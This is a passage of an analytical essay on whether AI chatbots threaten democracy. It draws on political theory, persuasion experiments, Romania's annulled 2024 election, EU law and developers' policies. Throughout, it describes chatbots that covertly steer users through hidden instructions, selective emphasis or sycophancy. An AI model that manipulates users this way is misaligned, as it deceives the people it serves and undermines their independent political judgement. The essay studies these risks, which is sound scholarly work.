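The distinction between changing beliefs and changing wants is not always clear, because wants can depend on beliefs. If Ana cares less about the hospital because she has heard a false story about cruel nurses, the truth may restore her concern. But it may come too late, after she has got used to not caring.

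False beliefs are also hard to correct. In the comparison with expert humans, the unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. If Ana needed two minutes to check each claim, she would have to find about 74 minutes before the vote. She is more likely to check none. Checking would not help her with the selective chatbot unless she thought to ask about the other 92 projects.

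### Are people so easy to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than others assume. They tend to reject messages that clash with what they already believe, and they want a reason to trust the speaker. This is partly why expensive political campaigns often achieve little.

A related argument is that the demand for falsehood matters more than the supply. Most people get their political news from established outlets. The minority who seek out conspiracy theories usually distrust those outlets already, and the internet gives them more material than they could read. AI could make such material cheaper to produce without enlarging its audience. Publishers also compete for trust and are glad to expose each other's mistakes.

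Simon made similar points about chatbots in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He expected people to discount what chatbots tell them, just as they discount politicians and newspapers they dislike.

Some experiments support this. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less well when they saw it as politically biased. In the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, although the difference could be due to chance. Chatbots also moved voters less in the Trump-Harris election, where most people had made up their minds, than in the Canadian and Polish elections, which fits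 Mercier's view.

Other results are harder to fit with Mercier's view. People who started out opposed to a position were not especially resistant. In the comparison with expert humans, 48 percent of initial opponents who talked to an AI system came to support the position, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various kinds of human persuader. Mercier could reply that changing your mind when you hear good arguments is the opposite of gullibility. That is fair where the claims were true, but participants could hardly tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones, so they were not filtering out many false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that whether persuasive AI systems tell the truth will depend more on the people who build and deploy them than on their audiences.

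The argument about demand also fits chatbots less well than it fits social media. It describes people who go looking for falsehoods, whereas Ana wants to know what the tax would cost her. A chatbot that was right about her rash and her rent can give her a false claim inside an otherwise useful answer. She also doesn't see a rival's correction beside it, as she might under a newspaper article that people were sharing. The relevant demand is for political conversation with a chatbot, which has been low so far. That is why the stealth chatbot so rarely got a chance to argue, but low demand no longer protects people once they start asking chatbots about politics.

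If people did become more suspicious of chatbots, they would be safer from manipulation, but they would also dismiss some true claims. If Ana stopped believing anything a chatbot told her, the invented clause about roads would no longer fool her, but she would also ignore a chatbot that had found a real one. Simon worried less about AI swinging elections than about governments, parties and the media using it carelessly, which could reduce people's trust in all of them.

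## Does democracy need preferences that politics has not shaped?

Even if no chatbot had ever mentioned the hospital tax, Ana's party, her union and the mayor would still have tried to influence her vote, through posters among other things. If shaping voters' preferences destroys self-government, it is hard to name an election in which voters governed themselves. A critic can therefore object that the argument from fabricated preferences proves too much, because if democracy needs preferences that politics has not shaped, no democracy has ever existed.

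The worry behind the argument is old. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) mentions Herodotus's story of Aristagoras, who failed to talk the king of Sparta into helping the Ionians against Persia but succeeded with the people of Athens. Herodotus thought this showed that a crowd is easier to deceive than one man.

One reply to the critic is that old influences don't excuse new ones. Defenders of nudges often point out that similar influences already surround us. Noggle answered that passengers on a crowded train jostle one another, but this doesn't make it acceptable to jostle someone deliberately to move them where you like. The reply is weaker in politics, because parties and advertisers also push people deliberately. Anyone who objects to the chatbot but not to the mayor's posters has to find some other difference.

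The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp offered a way to criticize manipulation without calling most campaigning manipulative. He called the middle ground between ideal deliberation and manipulation "strategic persuasion", and thought it did democracy little good or harm. The mayor's posters probably belong in this category, but so would a chatbot that argued openly and honestly, however many votes it changed. Whether that should worry anyone depends on what democracy is supposed to achieve, and theorists disagree about that.

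### Rulers whom voters can remove

Schumpeter thought that politics manufactures the popular will, and for democracy he required only that leaders compete for votes. He ruled out seizing power by force, but he allowed for competition that is unfair or even fraudulent, as competition between firms can be.

By that standard, the chatbot's owners don't end democracy when they defeat the hospital tax, because residents who dislike the result can still vote out the council. Democracy is in danger if the owners can also decide who wins the council elections, year after year, because then nobody in office has to fear the voters. To threaten democracy in Schumpeter's sense, an AI system would have to make one side practically unbeatable. The experiments so far don't come close to showing that any system can do this, and the effects of rival systems with similar reach and influence would cancel out.

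But this is reassuring only to people who expect very little from democracy. Two parties that both depended on the chatbot company could go for decades without proposing anything the company disliked, even if voters removed the ruling party at every election.

### Voters who follow their group

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that most people vote mainly out of loyalty to social groups and to the parties they associate with those groups. Many then adopt their party's positions on policy. If so, some of the preferences about taxes that surveys record really reflect party loyalty.

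Loyalty of this kind can protect voters from a chatbot's arguments. It may help explain why chatbots moved voters less in the United States than in Canada and Poland, and why X's ranked feed had no detectable effect on party identity. But a manipulator can also exploit loyalty. If Ana takes her lead from her union and her neighbours, someone could turn her against the tax by making them appear to have turned against it. Altman's imaginary campaign did something similar when it filled online forums with invented supporters.

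If Achen and Bartels are right, few voters have independent views on policy for an AI system to replace. The system could still do damage by impersonating the people voters trust to think about policy for them.

### Leaders who create the groups they represent

The political theorist Lisa Disch, whose books include *Making Constituencies* (2021), holds that representatives help create the groups and interests they claim to represent. For example, people on the east side of Ana's city may all live far from the hospital without thinking they have anything in common. Then a candidate tells them that the city has neglected "the east side" and promises them a clinic. They begin to see themselves as east siders with a shared grievance and demand. It makes little sense to ask what the east side wanted before the campaign, because nobody had yet thought of it as a group.

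Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, take a similar view of the people as a whole. They hold that there can be better and worse representations of what the people want, but that no collective will exists apart from the procedures used to find it. One of their reasons comes from the mathematics of voting. Suppose seven residents rank three ways to pay for the hospital:

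| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tax | Loan | Fees |
| 2 | Loan | Fees | Tax |
| 1 | Fees | Loan | Tax |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the tax wins with four. Another common method gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. The tax then gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, but the loan gets 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 and wins. Both methods are reasonable, yet they produce different winners from the same rankings.

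This is a problem for the simplest version of premise 1, in which a vote has authority because it reflects what people already wanted. But some ways of creating a majority may still be better than others. Disch proposes judging representation by how well it draws out objections from the people represented. When the candidate speaks for the east side at a public meeting, someone who lives there can stand up and disagree. But if a chatbot builds a majority through private messages, as Altman feared, the people in that majority have little chance to object to what it tells the others.

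### Citizens with little time for politics

Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* starts from the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power. He was writing in 2021, mainly about targeted messages and recommender systems.

He doubted that anyone could fully define manipulation, so he offered only a sufficient condition for wrongful manipulation. A canvasser meets it by leading Ana to a belief or an action through flawed reasoning, knowing that this works because she doesn't notice the flaw or can't correct it. The condition also requires that their purposes conflict, so that without the flaw she would have gone in a direction the canvasser didn't want. The flaw could be a premise the canvasser knows is false, such as the invented clause. It could also be fear or anger that interferes with her thinking, or a hasty inference such as guilt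 by association.

Christiano usually saw nothing wrong with enrolling staff in a pension plan by default, because the employer's purpose does not conflict with theirs. The employer relies on their inertia, but most of them would have chosen the plan anyway, given time to think.

Christiano introduced the idea of "objective" manipulation to cover campaigns that send messages to a whole country without trying to deceive any particular person. In this kind of manipulation, someone sets up a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning and aims it impersonally at many of them. Even if a message persuades only one person in a thousand, sending it to 10 million people persuades 10,000. The process counts as manipulation only if the people it works on aren't responsible for falling for it. People who could easily have seen through a message but let themselves get carried away may harm public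 debate, but Christiano didn't think their case threatened political equality.

He thought most people could not fairly be held responsible, because they have so little time for politics. In his model, which draws on the economist Anthony Downs, people gather information until learning more is no longer worth the time it takes. As an invented example, suppose the first hour of reading about the tax is worth 10 to Ana, and each further hour is worth 2 less than the one before. If she values an hour of her time at 7, she reads for two hours and stops, because the third hour would be worth only 6. She stops because she has a job and a family and her vote is one of thousands, not because she is lazy.

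How much people learn also depends on what Christiano called "free information", which they pick up without looking for it. In his model, employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they spend their time with others who do too. Employees do simple work, follow orders, have no union and mostly talk to one another, so they learn less about politics at work and get less practice in judging conflicting sources. They may not realise what they are missing, which is why Christiano thought it unfair to blame them. He stressed that the difference comes from their jobs, not their intelligence, and that the model shows only broad tendencies.

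Employers also have the advantage of money. Campaigns, broadcasting and targeted messages are expensive, so most are paid for by richer people, who tend to want less redistribution. Employers can therefore both send persuasive messages and see through them, while people without these advantages can do little of either. Everyone still has one vote, but Christiano compared having a vote without political understanding to having a car without knowing how to drive it or where to go.

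He doubted that algorithms were distinctive in most of the ways critics claimed. People don't know how campaign professionals design their advertisements either. Canvassers also keep records on voters, and algorithms don't have to exploit people's biases. He did think the amount of data, the precision of the targeting and the speed were new, but noted that they could also help people encounter opposing views.

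Christiano can therefore accept much of what the critic says about ordinary politics. He thinks some ordinary politics is manipulative too, and that AI may make an old inequality worse. So his remedies are broad, and include better schools in poor neighbourhoods, public vouchers that people could give to associations representing them, and stronger unions or workplaces where employees share in decisions. He cited research finding that union members are better informed about economic issues than other people in the same jobs.

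He called all this "extremely speculative", and later experiments support it only in part. Targeting mattered less than he feared, and much less than supplying a large number of claims. Checking those claims takes time, which the employees he describes lack. But he only hypothesized that poorly informed people are much easier to manipulate. If chatbots persuaded lawyers as easily as warehouse workers, the inequality would lie mainly in who can afford to send the messages.

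### Power over many people without a grave wrong to any

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, thought critics of AI systems that target and shape people's behaviour had paid too much attention to individual victims. They distinguished "interactional" objections, which concern what one party does to another, from "structural" ones, which concern the resulting social arrangements, including who holds power. They argued that the structural objections were usually stronger.

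Benn and Lazar used the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but can still shift a whole population. They argued that it doesn't gravely wrong the individuals affected.

Suppose one campaign manipulates Ana with a trick that was almost certain to work on her. Another campaign tries a trick on a hundred people, each with a one percent chance of falling for it, and only Tomas does. Benn and Lazar held that a failed attempt at manipulation is almost as wrong as a successful one with the same odds. So if the second campaign wronged Tomas as badly as the first wronged Ana, it wronged the other 99 people almost as badly too, even though the trick failed on them. Benn and Lazar found that implausible and concluded that Tomas has a weaker complaint than Ana.

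The doubtful step is the claim that a failed attempt at manipulation is almost as wrong as a successful one. Benn and Lazar argued that manipulation is wrong partly because it disrespects the person and partly because it damages their autonomy. A failed attempt may be just as disrespectful, but it doesn't damage autonomy. Someone who thinks the damage matters most can say that the second campaign wronged Tomas as badly as the first wronged Ana, but wronged the other 99 far less.

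The structural objection applies even if nobody has a serious personal complaint. Benn and Lazar thought it wrong that a few people could influence whole populations without a legitimate claim to that power. Users individually agreed to terms of service, but those agreements don't authorise a company to shape a country's politics.

They also thought the influence could do harm even if it didn't work. They compared the situation to suspecting that some fellow citizens are Cylons, humanlike robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that a central controller can reprogram. If Tomas believed, even mistakenly, that half his neighbours simply repeated what a chatbot told them, he would see little point in arguing with them. Only the company would have the data to show whether he was right.

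This gives the critic a better answer than Noggle's train does. A newspaper owner with the same reach and as little accountability would be open to the same objection, whatever preferences voters had beforehand. But the objection still needs some evidence of effects. If a chatbot can't change many minds, its owner has little power over opinion, and exaggerated warnings about it may cause some of the distrust that worried Benn and Lazar. When Velez and colleagues tested a stealthy chatbot on basic income, it barely changed anyone's views.

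Benn and Lazar admitted they had no attractive remedy. Requiring companies to promote accurate information would give them even more say over what people believe, and they thought giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be worse still. They held that no individual has a claim to any particular distribution of power, so a community has to decide together how to distribute it. The vote in Ana's city on whether the company's chatbot may keep talking about politics is one such decision, and residents would have to discuss it while many of them were using the chatbot.

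### Changing minds by exchanging reasons

Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate partly because citizens have exchanged reasons about it and taken one another's arguments seriously. They expect this process to change preferences, so they care about how politics shapes preferences, not whether it does.

According to Noggle, Fishkin objected to manipulation because it distorts the public will, and he recommended deliberation as the remedy. Assaf Sharon was less hopeful, because citizens bring any opinions already manufactured for them into the discussion, and the discussion gives manipulators another chance to influence them.

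A chatbot that persuades people with accurate facts gives them reasons, which is part of what deliberative democrats want. But the exchange is one-sided, because the chatbot has no vote for them to change. If Ana tells Tomas about hospital waiting lists, he can tell her what the tax would do to his household budget, and either of them may change their vote. If every resident discussed the tax only with the chatbot, they might all be well informed without having given one another any reasons.

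### AI as an aid to deliberation

Good discussion among citizens is scarce. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, a tiny fraction of the people their recommendations would affect. They argue that AI could extend deliberation to many more people by translating, moderating discussions and summarising thousands of comments, as long as people still do the reasoning.

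Downs's rule suggests how such help could reduce the inequality that worried Christiano. Suppose a trustworthy chatbot lets Ana learn in half an hour what used to take an hour. Each lesson now costs her 3.5 instead of 7, so she takes four, worth 10, 8, 6 and 4. She still spends two hours on the tax but learns twice as much. The benefit could be greatest for people who had the least help before, but only if the chatbot's owners aren't using it to mislead them.

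Enríquez and colleagues describe some encouraging experiments. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and others had a language model suggest more considerate wording to people discussing politics with opponents. The conversations improved, and the participants' views on policy didn't shift. In Enríquez's own 2025 experiment, a chatbot asked people to explain their positions without giving them any new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they had considered other perspectives and not because their arguments had improved. The chatbot was similar to the Socratic tutor that Koralus proposed.

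Other tools are meant to find out what a group can agree on. The Habermas Machine, for example, drafts a joint statement from what each participant has written, collects their criticisms and revises the draft. Revel and Pénigaud propose a related tool, the AI Reflector. A language model would first discuss an open question with each person privately, offering facts or other people's experiences, and would then summarise where the group agrees and where it doesn't. They recommend using the summary to help people think about what to do, and never as a binding decision.

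In Isaac Asimov's cautionary story *Franchise* (1955), a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Some researchers already use language models to predict how individuals would judge proposals those people haven't seen. In one such project, 84 percent of participants said the statement the system assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But a government that claimed to know exactly what people wanted could dismiss its critics as wrong about what they themselves want.

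Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal decisions. They argue that people with opposing interests need a fair and transparent procedure, and that taking part in it is valuable in itself. They think the models could do more good in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

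Even a summary gives power to whoever produces it. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models underrepresent minority views when they summarise opinions, and that the order of the comments affects the result. If the council read only a summary of 10,000 comments on the hospital tax, it might miss a small group of patients with an unusual problem. Sycophancy is another danger. Enríquez and colleagues also describe experiments in which chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain. People considered those chatbots unbiased, but considered equally slanted chatbots that disagreed with them biased. Someone who wants a chatbot to help them think might therefore choose one that agrees with them, even though it is the least likely to help.

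Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on deliberation and on assemblies chosen by lot, and recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Achen and Bartels's work also supports studying lasting publics. Ana's union is one example, since it will still exist at the next election, whereas an assembly meets for only a few weekends.

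### Can an AI system take part as a citizen would?

In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . .Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) considers what would be missing if citizens deliberated with an AI system that argued as well as any person. Pressly imagines Citibot, a free, publicly owned system that is patient, well informed and open to every style of speech. It might seem an ideal partner for someone like Ana, who has little time and few people to ask.

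Pressly objects that partners in democratic deliberation are equals who share a situation. Tomas will have to pay the hospital tax if it passes, and he may need the hospital one day. Ana can imagine having been born in his place. Citibot pays no tax and can't fall ill, and the law can't punish it. Ana can also close the app whenever she likes, but Tomas will still live next door if she walks away from an argument with him.

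This objection would remain however good the technology became, but it applies only to treating an AI system as a fellow citizen. People can learn from an AI system without treating it as one, just as they learn from books. Pressly therefore also worries about using such systems merely for practice. People who get used to a patient and articulate partner may lose patience with neighbours who ramble, get facts wrong or refuse to change their minds. They may also get worse at judging arguments for themselves. Pressly cites a study in which students who wrote essays with a language model found the task easier but thought less critically about the model's output.

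The evidence that this would happen in politics is indirect, and Pressly concedes that in some experiments AI moderators have made people more tolerant of opposing views. Pressly suspects that this tolerance may extend only to views that a machine has rephrased, not to the people who hold them. Researchers could test that by having participants meet their opponents in person some weeks later.

Some systems now go further and deliberate in the user's place. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) deployed Habermolt, in which users' AI agents deliberate with one another. They call this "AI-delegated deliberation" and say that its challenges are poorly understood. If Ana's agent heard about Tomas's household budget from his agent and softened its position on the tax, the two agents might reach a compromise that both neighbours could accept. But Ana would not have heard Tomas's reasons herself, and she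 might still vote as she would have before.

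## Where have courts, lawmakers and AI developers drawn the line?

A court that has to confirm an election result must decide how much outside influence on voters is too much for the result to bind the losers, a question philosophers can leave open. On 6 December 2024 the Constitutional Court of Romania annulled a presidential election partly because it judged that a digital campaign had manipulated the voters. The judges' grounds were narrower than the argument from fabricated preferences, although the ruling at first appears to accept it.

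### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, came first in the opening round on 24 November with nearly 23 percent of the vote. Two other candidates asked the court to annul the round, alleging that rivals had broken campaign finance rules and deceived voters. The court ordered a recount, and on 2 December it confirmed the result and allowed the runoff to go ahead on 8 December. On 4 December the president declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff, the judges unanimously cancelled the whole election and ordered a new one.

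Meilă (2024) reports in *Constitutional Court of Romania annuls entire electoral process in presidential elections* that the notes alleged that someone had spent a million euros on TikTok campaigning and that a state-sponsored group had been active online. The Polish research institute PISM (2024) adds that the TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu had more than eight million followers and that there had been about 85,000 failed cyberattacks.

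The Constitutional Court of Romania's ten-page ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), contains little of this. The judges held that voters' freedom to form an opinion includes a right to correct information and to protection from undue influence through unlawful and disproportionate acts. In their view, one candidate, whom they did not name, had violated that freedom. He had benefited from aggressive promotion that got around electoral law and abused social media algorithms. They thought the manipulation "all the more evident" because his campaign material lacked the labels the law requires. They also said platforms had given him preferential treatment, which distorted the expression of the voters' will.

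The court's other findings concerned fairness between candidates. It reasoned that one candidate's extra exposure online had reduced the others' exposure in direct proportion. He had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which the judges found incompatible with the size of the campaign and with the declassified notes.

They mentioned artificial intelligence several times but never described a system or what it had done. They named no foreign state and didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. They pointed to the new documents but didn't otherwise explain why they had voided an election they had found valid four days earlier. A legal commentary published the next day, Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), called the decision extreme and deeply concerning in a state governed by the rule of law.

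### Control, influence or broken rules?

The court found violations of the rules on labelling and campaign finance. It also asserted that the campaign had influenced voters by distorting what they expressed. It did not find that anyone controlled the result, because the judges never considered whether anyone could have secured it in less favourable conditions. Their inference from missing labels to manipulated votes is weak, since a missing label shows that voters may not have known who was behind a video, but not that the video changed their minds.

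Officials have since put more emphasis on the broken rules. In an interview reported in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, said the grounds were voters' electoral rights, candidates' right to stand for election, and a blatant disregard of campaign finance rules. She recalled "a spectacular surge in popularity" while declared expenses were zero.

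Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, went further on 27 November 2026, saying that the court had annulled the vote over undeclared spending and not over Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). He clarified the same day that he had meant the legal basis of the decision, and that Russia may still have tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*). On 3 December he said that Georgescu had had connections with Russia, which a long-promised report would describe (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Two years after the annulment, that report has still not been published.

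### What would count as proof

The president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may cancel an election. The Commission declined to judge the Romanian facts, but its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) set out a test that can be applied to them.

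A court needs clearly established facts that prove significant irregularities that may have affected the outcome. The Commission thought requiring proof that they did affect it would be too demanding. It is both necessary and sufficient to show convincingly that the result could have been different without them. Some countries accept a possible effect, while others, including Romania, appear to require that an effect be more likely than not. When a court acts on its own initiative, as the Romanian court did, it must itself explain what evidence convinced it.

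The test is easy to apply to counting errors. If the winner led a district by 3,000 votes, losing 5,000 ballots may have changed the result, but losing 500 can't have. Nobody can easily count the votes affected by a campaign violation. The Commission still thought that gross violations could profoundly affect opinion, and that judges should be able to annul an election over them in extreme cases. Given the difficulty of counting, it wanted the judges to be especially open about their method and reasoning.

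The Romanian judges did not calculate how many votes would have had to change to alter the outcome, and the number depends on which outcome is meant. Georgescu won about 2.12 million votes and the candidate in third place about 1.77 million, so Georgescu would have missed the runoff only without some 350,000 of his votes, or about one in six. To show that irregularities had more likely than not won him that many, the court would have needed some evidence about why people voted for him. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so almost any irregularity in a country of that size may have decided who faced him in the runoff. A test that requires only a possible effect on the outcome is therefore very easy to pass in a close race, and it gives courts the most power over the elections in which voters are most evenly divided.

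The Commission also distinguished a campaign's message from its conduct. Politicians' statements are mostly value judgments that freedom of expression protects, and the Commission found it "currently hard to see" how a candidate's messages could justify an annulment. A candidate does not break any rule simply by being very successful online. Hidden sponsorship and undeclared spending can break the rules, because ordinary campaign finance law applies to TikTok as it does to television. A court must still establish whether unpaid supporters, paid promoters or a foreign state produced the support, and whether it counts as part of the candidate's campaign. The Commission added that a decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. The Romanian notes were public by the time the court ruled, but they were still summaries by the intelligence services, and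 the court did not test them in a hearing with the candidate.

Later investigations have supplied better evidence of an operation. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* describes a September 2025 report in which the general prosecutor's office alleged that companies linked to Russia had built a network of more than 2,000 Facebook pages, copies of news websites and AI-generated content. The report alleged that the network first used anti-government material to gather receptive audiences, then switched to supporting Georgescu as polling day approached. If this is right, the operators prepared an audience before they needed it, much like the owners in premise 2. But the prosecutors did not show how many people voted differently as a result.

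Romanians also had their own reasons for voting as they did. Elena Lasconi, who came second, campaigned against corruption and the failures of the political class too. Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Romanian office of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, told Green European Journal that many voters felt shut out from opportunity as inequality widened. A voter who had been angry about corruption for ten years and found Georgescu through a paid video in November already wanted less corruption, and the video gave them a new belief about who would deliver it. It would be odd to call that preference fabricated, even if the payment was illegal.

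### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Romania's judges had to decide after people had voted, while the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) tries to stop some kinds of manipulation beforehand. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. A system breaks the ban only if it meets several conditions at once.

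It must use a subliminal technique, or one that is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to them or others, or be reasonably likely to.

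Suppose Ana's city were in the EU. The covert chatbot, which slips arguments against the hospital tax into answers about something else, probably meets the first condition. It would be harder to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide, given how little the stealth chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues persuaded people. Significant harm would be even harder to show. The Act's preamble describes it mainly as damage to health or finances, and a voter who loses a referendum has not obviously suffered either. A patient who loses a hospital might have, but a lawyer would have to trace the closure through thousands of votes to the chatbot.

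The careless chatbot, which states claims without checking them, seems to fall outside the article because nobody chose the false ones on purpose. The selective chatbot is an arguable case, since its owners could reply that it did what advertisers do, and the preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A recommender system that learned by itself to shift users' politics is also hard to classify. The article covers a distorting "effect" as well as an aim, and the preamble does not require an intention to cause harm, but the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative. Lawyers will have to argue about whose purpose counts when the system learned the technique in training.

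The Act classes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, as high-risk. Such systems are allowed, but their makers have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The category leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvasser's route. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

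Whether a system falls into this category depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A persuasion chatbot that a firm openly sells to campaigns would therefore qualify, but owners who hide a political instruction inside a general assistant would not have declared that purpose.

### Rules for political advertising

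The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, might apply to those owners. The Romanian judges quoted its preamble, on advertising that hides its political nature or comes from sponsors outside the EU, although most of its rules did not apply until October 2025. Under the regulation, each political advertisement must carry a label that states who sponsored it, which vote it concerns and whether the sponsor used targeting. A linked notice must give further details, including the amount spent. Online advertisers may target people only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote.

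The definition covers messages that an organisation produces in-house as well as those it pays others to spread, as long as they are both likely and designed to influence a vote, including a local one. A hidden instruction to argue against the hospital tax could well qualify, and each unlabelled reply would then break the law, but enforcement would depend on someone finding the instruction. The regulation doesn't cover a slant that nobody designed, or opinions that people express in a personal capacity, even if they recently got those opinions from a chatbot.

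Labels also may not make AI much less persuasive. Warnings did not reduce the biased writing assistant's effect, and chatbots in the election experiments swayed voters who knew the chatbots' aim. If the owners put "paid for by opponents of the hospital tax" above every conversation, Ana would no longer be deceived about the source, but the conversation might still persuade her almost as well.

A third EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services, including recommender systems, create for elections. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the act in December 2024, after the Romanian notes appeared. Green European Journal reported in mid-2026 that the case was still open.

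### What AI developers allow

Developers can act faster than courts, but mostly under rules they wrote themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. The leading companies disagree about whether those frameworks should cover persuasion.

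OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among four kinds of risk to measure before releasing a model. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list, saying it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political use and its investigations of misuse. A high score for persuasion therefore no longer triggers safeguards under the framework.

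OpenAI's rules for users, as revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lets a model write general persuasive political content but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. The February 2025 version also barred models from steering users towards an agenda of the models' own, whether by psychological manipulation or by "selective emphasis or omission". That rule would cover a chatbot that steers users by choosing which facts to mention, which the law may not cover. The rule against targeting fits the evidence less well. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using personal details made messages only very slightly more persuasive, while including more claims made them much more so.

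Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its own framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to control than to influence, because it requires an effect that is both large and repeatable. A model that moved opinion by three points could fall well short of the threshold and still decide a close referendum.

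Most of Anthropic's rules are in a document of principles on which it trains its chatbot Claude. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage users to think independently instead of relying on it. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is Benn and Lazar's point about stochastic manipulation. The guidance also resembles what Koralus wanted from an AI tutor. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

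Claude may still write a one-sided speech when a user asks for one. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also allowed customers to produce ordinary campaign material, while forbidding deception and the targeting of voters, so a campaign could use Claude for some of what OpenAI prohibits. The document is unusual in covering the developer's own conduct. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, for example by manipulating an election with large-scale disinformation, even if Anthropic asks. Misuse by the owners is also the right thing to worry about in Ana's city. But Anthropic writes the document, trains Claude and could rewrite the rule, so outsiders still have to trust the company or test the model.

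### Who decides what voters may hear?

Any rule against political manipulation gives someone the power to decide which political speech is manipulative. In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Panagopoulou (2025) asked who would label news as true, false or disputed, and on what principles. She observed that a law that entrenched one view of the facts could favour one side and so indirectly manipulate the electorate. She still supported transparent algorithms and criminal penalties for harmful political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people).

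The Romanian case gives this objection some force. A court that protects a right to be "correctly informed" has to decide what is correct, and an incumbent government could exploit that power. In one poll soon after the annulment, 62 percent of respondents called it a bad decision. Georgescu's supporters treat the annulment as proof that officials stole the election, and a January 2026 poll found him the most trusted politician in the country. Trust may also have fallen for other reasons, including tax rises, so the judges may still have been right, but the case shows that cancelling a vote to restore confidence, which was one of the court's stated aims, can fail badly.

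The same objection applies to companies. If OpenAI forbids campaigning and Anthropic permits it, two private firms have decided how far millions of people may use AI in politics, and voters can't remove either firm.

The Venice Commission offers most of an answer by recommending rules on who pays for campaign messages, what they must disclose and whether rivals get a fair chance to reply, rather than on what the messages say. A judge can establish that a video had no label or that a candidate hid a million euros without deciding whether the video was true. The Commission also wanted candidates to have minimum access to privately owned online media and to AI tools for their campaigns. This access matters because, unlike a label, a rival with similar reach can cancel much of a persuader's effect.

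The Commission's call for equality between candidates is harder to apply without judging content. It wanted rules to stop platforms' algorithms favouring some parties over others, with independent audits. An auditor can count how often a feed shows each candidate. But to decide whether a chatbot treats the hospital tax fairly, the auditor has to judge which facts matter. Presenting an equal number of arguments for each side would be misleading if one side's were mostly false.

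Rules that ignore content can still reduce speech. Google and Meta responded to the EU's advertising regulation by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, complaining that the rules were unworkable. Established parties can still reach voters through broadcasters and local branches, but a new group trying to save a hospital has fewer options. Feeds and chatbots continue to operate, and the group might want to respond to what voters see there.
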